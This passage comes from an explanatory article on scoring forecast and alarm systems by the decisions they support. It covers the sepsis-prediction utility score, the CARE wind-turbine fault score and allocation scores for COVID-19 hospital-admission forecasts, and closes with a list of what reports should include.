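In their journal article on the competition, the organisers (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) justify the general shape of the score by saying that false alarms waste attention, encourage overuse of antibiotics and make staff trust the program less. They add that hospitals can choose their own values for the score. But researchers may keep the defaults, as Mohammad, Arunachalam and colleagues (2024) did in *Early Prediction of Onset of Sepsis in Clinical Setting* for a model at a New York hospital. The model's utility was 0.494 on test data and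 0.378 on patients from a later period.

The competition did show that a score based on decisions can reveal problems that AUC misses. Teams had training data from two hospital systems but none from the third. The programs' rankings by AUC and by utility had correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 at the first two systems, but only 0.05 at the third. Reyna and colleagues report in their conference paper that the winning program's utility score was 0.43 at each of the first two and −0.12 at the third. A negative score means that never raising an alarm would have been better.

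The programs ranked almost the same by AUC at the third system as at the others. This suggests that the better programs were still better at ranking patients by risk, but that thresholds chosen at the first two systems didn't suit the third. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it couldn't show that mismatch.

### The wind-turbine score

Wind-farm operators want to find failing parts before a turbine stops. Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024), in *CARE to Compare*, published 95 stretches of turbine data, of which 44 lead up to a fault and 51 are normal. Their score is

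CARE = (coverage + earliness + reliability + 2 × accuracy) ÷ 5

Coverage measures how well the program's alarms match the labelled faulty periods, reading by reading. Reliability does the same for whole stretches of data. Both use

F = 1.25 × hits ÷ (1.25 × hits + 0.25 × misses + false alarms)

so one false alarm lowers the score as much as four misses. Accuracy is the share of readings in the normal stretches that raise no alarm. It counts double so that normal data has nearly as much influence as faulty data.

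Earliness gives full weight to alarms in the first half of the warning period before a fault, and the weight then falls steadily to zero. An alarm halfway through a two-day warning period gets the same weight as one halfway through a 60-day period. Only the second leaves time for a repair, because the repair team needs a fixed number of days to order a part and book a crane.

Two rules prevent easy ways of gaming the score. A program that detects nothing scores 0, and one whose accuracy is below 0.5 gets its accuracy as its score. Under the second rule, a program that alarms constantly scores 0; it would otherwise score at least 0.3 because it has perfect earliness and moderate reliability. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the best program that Gück and colleagues tested, a neural network trained on normal operation, scores 0.66.

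Under the reliability measure, a fault counts as detected only when a counter reaches 72. The counter rises by one with each suspicious ten-minute reading and falls by one with each normal one, so reaching 72 takes at least 12 hours. The rule filters out brief false alarms, but an operator who used it would lose half a day of lead time. Gück and colleagues also show how to give expensive faults more weight, but they didn't do so themselves because two of the three wind farms had no data on repair costs.

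### Scoring a forecast by the decision it leads to

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) scores a forecast by how much need would go unmet if someone used it to share out a limited supply. This avoids choosing weights for accuracy and timing.

Suppose there are K units of a medical resource to divide among several places. The forecast gives a range of possible needs for each place, with probabilities. The best division, if the forecast is right, gives every place the same chance of having enough. Once the true needs are known, the score is

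allocation score = unmet need − unmet need that nobody could have avoided

A perfect score is 0. In one of their examples, ten units are divided according to the forecast, with two going to the first place and eight to the second. The first turns out to need one unit and the second ten, so two units of need go unmet in the second place. Because the total need was 11, even someone who knew the future would have left one unit unmet. The score is the difference between the two shortfalls, which is 1.

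The allocation score depends on whether a forecast gets the relative needs right, since that is all a planner has to know to divide a fixed supply. A forecast that doubled the expected need in both places would lead to the same division and get the same score.

Gerding and colleagues applied this to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the American states, made two weeks ahead during the Omicron wave. They imagined 15,000 units to share out, one for each new patient. They compared the result with the *weighted interval score*, a standard measure that favours narrow forecast ranges that contain the true value. Lower is better on both. These are some of the results for 3 January 2022, near the national peak:

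| Forecast | Avoidable unmet need | Rank out of 10 | Weighted interval score | Rank out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 1 | 133 | 4 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 3 | 91 | 1 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 8 | 102 | 2 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 9 | 129 | 3 |

JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the true numbers in many states, but following them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select generally forecast too few admissions, which hurt its interval score, but it was better at identifying which states would need the most.

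The two rankings were more alike on average over 13 weeks than in that one week. The same four forecasts came top on both measures, in a different order. More worrying for the forecasters, dividing the supply by population, without any forecast, left less avoidable unmet need than using any individual model. Only a combination of many models did better.

The choice of measure matters most when supply is close to need. When supply is far below or far above need, nearly any division does about equally well. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that the resource was hypothetical and that the score ignores fairness. The score also assumes that the resource meets a need without preventing it, as a hospital bed does. A crew that prevents events changes the outcome the analyst would use for scoring, and it can go out again later the same day. For a crew service, the closest equivalent is the replay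 of past alarms described earlier.

### What to report

Readers have different crews, distances and costs, so they need enough detail to work out the result for themselves. A report on a forecast-driven response system should give:

- the rules for matching alarms to events and merging repeats, and any events left out
- the spread of lead times, including the share of all events caught at several required leads
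- the number of false alarms per calendar day in actual use, next to the number planned
- the busy time of a dispatch, with travel, work and cooldown listed separately
- the number of crews on duty, and the share of alarms that found none free
- events prevented as a share of all events and as a share of dispatches, with the method used to estimate them
- the counts behind every percentage, with a margin of error.

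The margin of error is especially important when events are few. TimesNet caught six of 18 anomalies in the IBM data, a recall of 33% (95% interval about 16% to 56%). The improved GRU caught five, a recall of 28% (95% interval about 13% to 51%). The data can't show which model would catch more anomalies next year.
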